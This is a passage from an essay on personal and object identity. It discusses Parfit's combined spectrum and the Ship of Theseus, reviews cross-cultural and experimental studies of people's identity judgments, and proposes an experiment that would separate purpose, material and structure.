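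If the surgeons altered only Parfit's memories and character, someone could say that he survives every operation because his body does. Someone could also say that he survives if they only replaced his cells with exact duplicates, since his mind would remain. The combined spectrum changes both. At its far end, neither his body nor his mind remains, so almost everyone agrees that the woman who wakes up isn't Parfit.

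Neighbouring cases in the spectrum hardly differ, as in Unger's series of brain operations, so anyone who thinks identity must be all or nothing has to believe there is a sharp line somewhere between them. Parfit finds such a line very hard to believe in. He concludes that "Will I survive?" is an empty question in the middle cases, as he thinks it is when a person divides.

Measuring shared information doesn't reveal a natural place to draw the line. Suppose Parfit has 1,000 yes-or-no traits, half of which match Garbo's by chance, and the surgeons replace a random selection of them with hers. The arithmetic is the same as for the planks. Replacing the first 1% of his traits removes 45 bits of shared information, going from 49% to 50% removes about 8, and going from 99% to 100% removes less than a tenth of a bit. The largest drop comes at the start, where people would be least likely to say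 that Parfit dies.

A defender of brute identity could accept the sharp line, but no number of operations would reveal where it is.

In *The Fuzzy Pattern Theory of Identity*, the forum writer ete rejects a sharp boundary between being and not being the same person. With good enough technology, engineers could change a person atom by atom into an identical twin, a monkey or a rock, and any exact boundary would make one imperceptible change decide whether the result was still that person. On this view, "I" is a fuzzy concept centred on the person's present self. Other arrangements of matter count as "I" to the extent that they resemble that self in ways the person values, so losing a leg might move an athlete further from the centre than it would move a novelist. Because small differences add up, resemblance isn't transitive, as identity is, so it can replace identity for some purposes but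 can't be the same relation.

The speed of the change affects the chain connecting Parfit to the woman at the end, but not how much he resembles her. If surgeons replaced 1% of his cells every month for many years, the chain would consist of small steps. A single operation with the same result would be one very large step. Anyone who thinks the slow treatment preserves him and the sudden one kills him is therefore relying on continuity, and has to explain why the months in between matter so much.

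Ordinary people seem to set a high threshold for saying that someone is gone. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, describe a study by Finlay and Starmans about a man called Tom who receives brain tissue from a dead donor. Most participants agreed that Tom's identity had changed if he received 100% of the donor's tissue, but not if he received 75% or less. Tom kept his own body, though, so the study covers only part of Parfit's spectrum.

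### What people say about the ship

Philosophers disagree about whether Hobbes's story is difficult. According to Rose and colleagues, Brian Smart thought the repaired ship was obviously the original, while David Wiggins called the case "irreclaimably paradoxical". The team collected answers from 2,722 people in 22 countries and analysed those of the 2,426 who passed a comprehension check. In their version, John has gradually replaced every plank of his rowboat, Drifter, and has just built another boat from the old planks. Two friends who want to borrow Drifter disagree about which boat it is.

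Overall, 64% chose the repaired boat, but the figure varied widely, with 82% of 90 Italian students and 50% of 77 Mongolian students choosing it. Among 56 indigenous Nasa people of Colombia, 71% chose the boat made of the old planks. So did 63% of 38 Bedouin participants in Israel, though that sample is too small to rule out an even split. People on both sides were about 79% certain on average. Careful thinkers were more divided. Among those who got all three questions right on a short reasoning test, 58% chose the repaired boat, compared with 76% of those who got all three wrong.

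Rose and colleagues conclude that people everywhere use both form and matter but give them different weights. *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2023) argues that these results don't show whether the story is a genuine puzzle. Two confident groups can disagree without anyone feeling torn, and the participants couldn't answer "both" or "neither". The wording's references to "normal maintenance" and an outing may also have biased participants towards the boat that had been in use.

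### Purpose, structure and material

Many people seem to track what a thing is for. In *Persistence Through Function Preservation*, Rose gave 320 people stories in which John replaces all the parts of a rowboat, an unfamiliar organism or a rock, then assembles the old parts. In some versions, only one of the two resulting objects still did what the original did. The boat rowed perfectly, and touching the organism or the rock relieved John's eczema. People answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where low numbers meant that the object with new parts was the original and high numbers meant that the object with the old parts was.

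| Object | New parts keep the function | No function mentioned | Old parts keep the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowboat | 2.79 | 3.75 | 5.03 |
| Organism | 2.94 | 3.72 | 4.81 |
| Rock | 3.27 | 4.16 | 5.75 |

Rose takes this as evidence that people think an object lasts as long as it serves its purpose. Since rocks don't have purposes, he concludes that philosophers should ignore common sense about persistence. But participants may have used function as a clue to hidden structure. If a rock has stopped relieving eczema, its chemistry has probably changed in a way nobody can see, so a participant who cared only about hidden structure would give the same answers.

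Zeng and Rips's *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity* provides some support for this interpretation. They told 58 students about objects that split into two pieces and asked how likely each piece was to be the original. Some of the objects' functions depended on shape, such as using a tube for pole jumping, and others depended on material, such as burning a candle. Pieces that kept their function got higher ratings, and so did pieces of objects whose function depended on shape. Losing a function lowered ratings more when the function depended on material. Zeng and Rips suggest that a piece of candle that won't burn makes people suspect that the substance itself has changed. A second experiment, which analysed data from 30 students, found the same pattern, and also found that whether students thought of the original as an object or as a substance accounted for about 28% of the effect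 of the type of function.

Judgments about persons are harder to explain by shared information. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people expect a change in their memories or in widely shared moral beliefs, such as that murder is wrong, to alter who they are more than a change in their preferences would. If 99% of people think murder is wrong, learning whether someone thinks so provides only 0.08 bits on average and barely helps tell people apart, whereas learning a preference that divides the population evenly provides 1 bit. If people judged identity by how much distinctive information survives, they should expect a change in that preference to alter them more. Participants' answers instead tracked how much they thought a change would affect their relationships.

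But as with the teletransporter stories, the answers may not be about strict identity. Two preregistered studies in *one but not the same* support this criticism of earlier experiments on personal identity. When the researchers asked instead how people would use names and pronouns such as "I" and "she", they found no evidence that the changes affected ordinary judgments of identity.

Whether people judge something to be the same person or object can also depend on whether there is a rival candidate. In experiments by De Freitas and Rips, participants imagined a machine that duplicated them. They were more likely to identify with the copy if the original died, and tended to switch back if the original was revived. Hobbes's story always includes two rival ships, so we can't tell from it what people would think of either ship alone.

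A better experiment would therefore describe only one later object and separate the three explanations:

- **Purpose.** The boat stays intact, but the lake dries up and nobody can row it any more. If purpose matters in itself, people should become less willing to call it Drifter. If they use purpose only as a clue to structure, the empty lake should make no difference.
- **Material.** John replaces every plank with new wood but copies each notch and the pattern of the grain. The boat then has all the old information and none of the old matter. If material matters in itself, people should rate this boat no higher than one with plain new planks.
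- **Structure.** John reuses all the old planks but changes between 0% and 100% of the plan, while the boat continues to row equally well. If shared structure matters, ratings should fall as he changes more of it.

Shared structure would best explain the ratings if the dry lake had no effect, copying the marks raised ratings almost to those of an untouched boat, and ratings fell steadily as the plan changed. If people still preferred the original wood when every notch and line of grain was the same, they would be responding to something about the wood's history that no one could learn by observing the boat.
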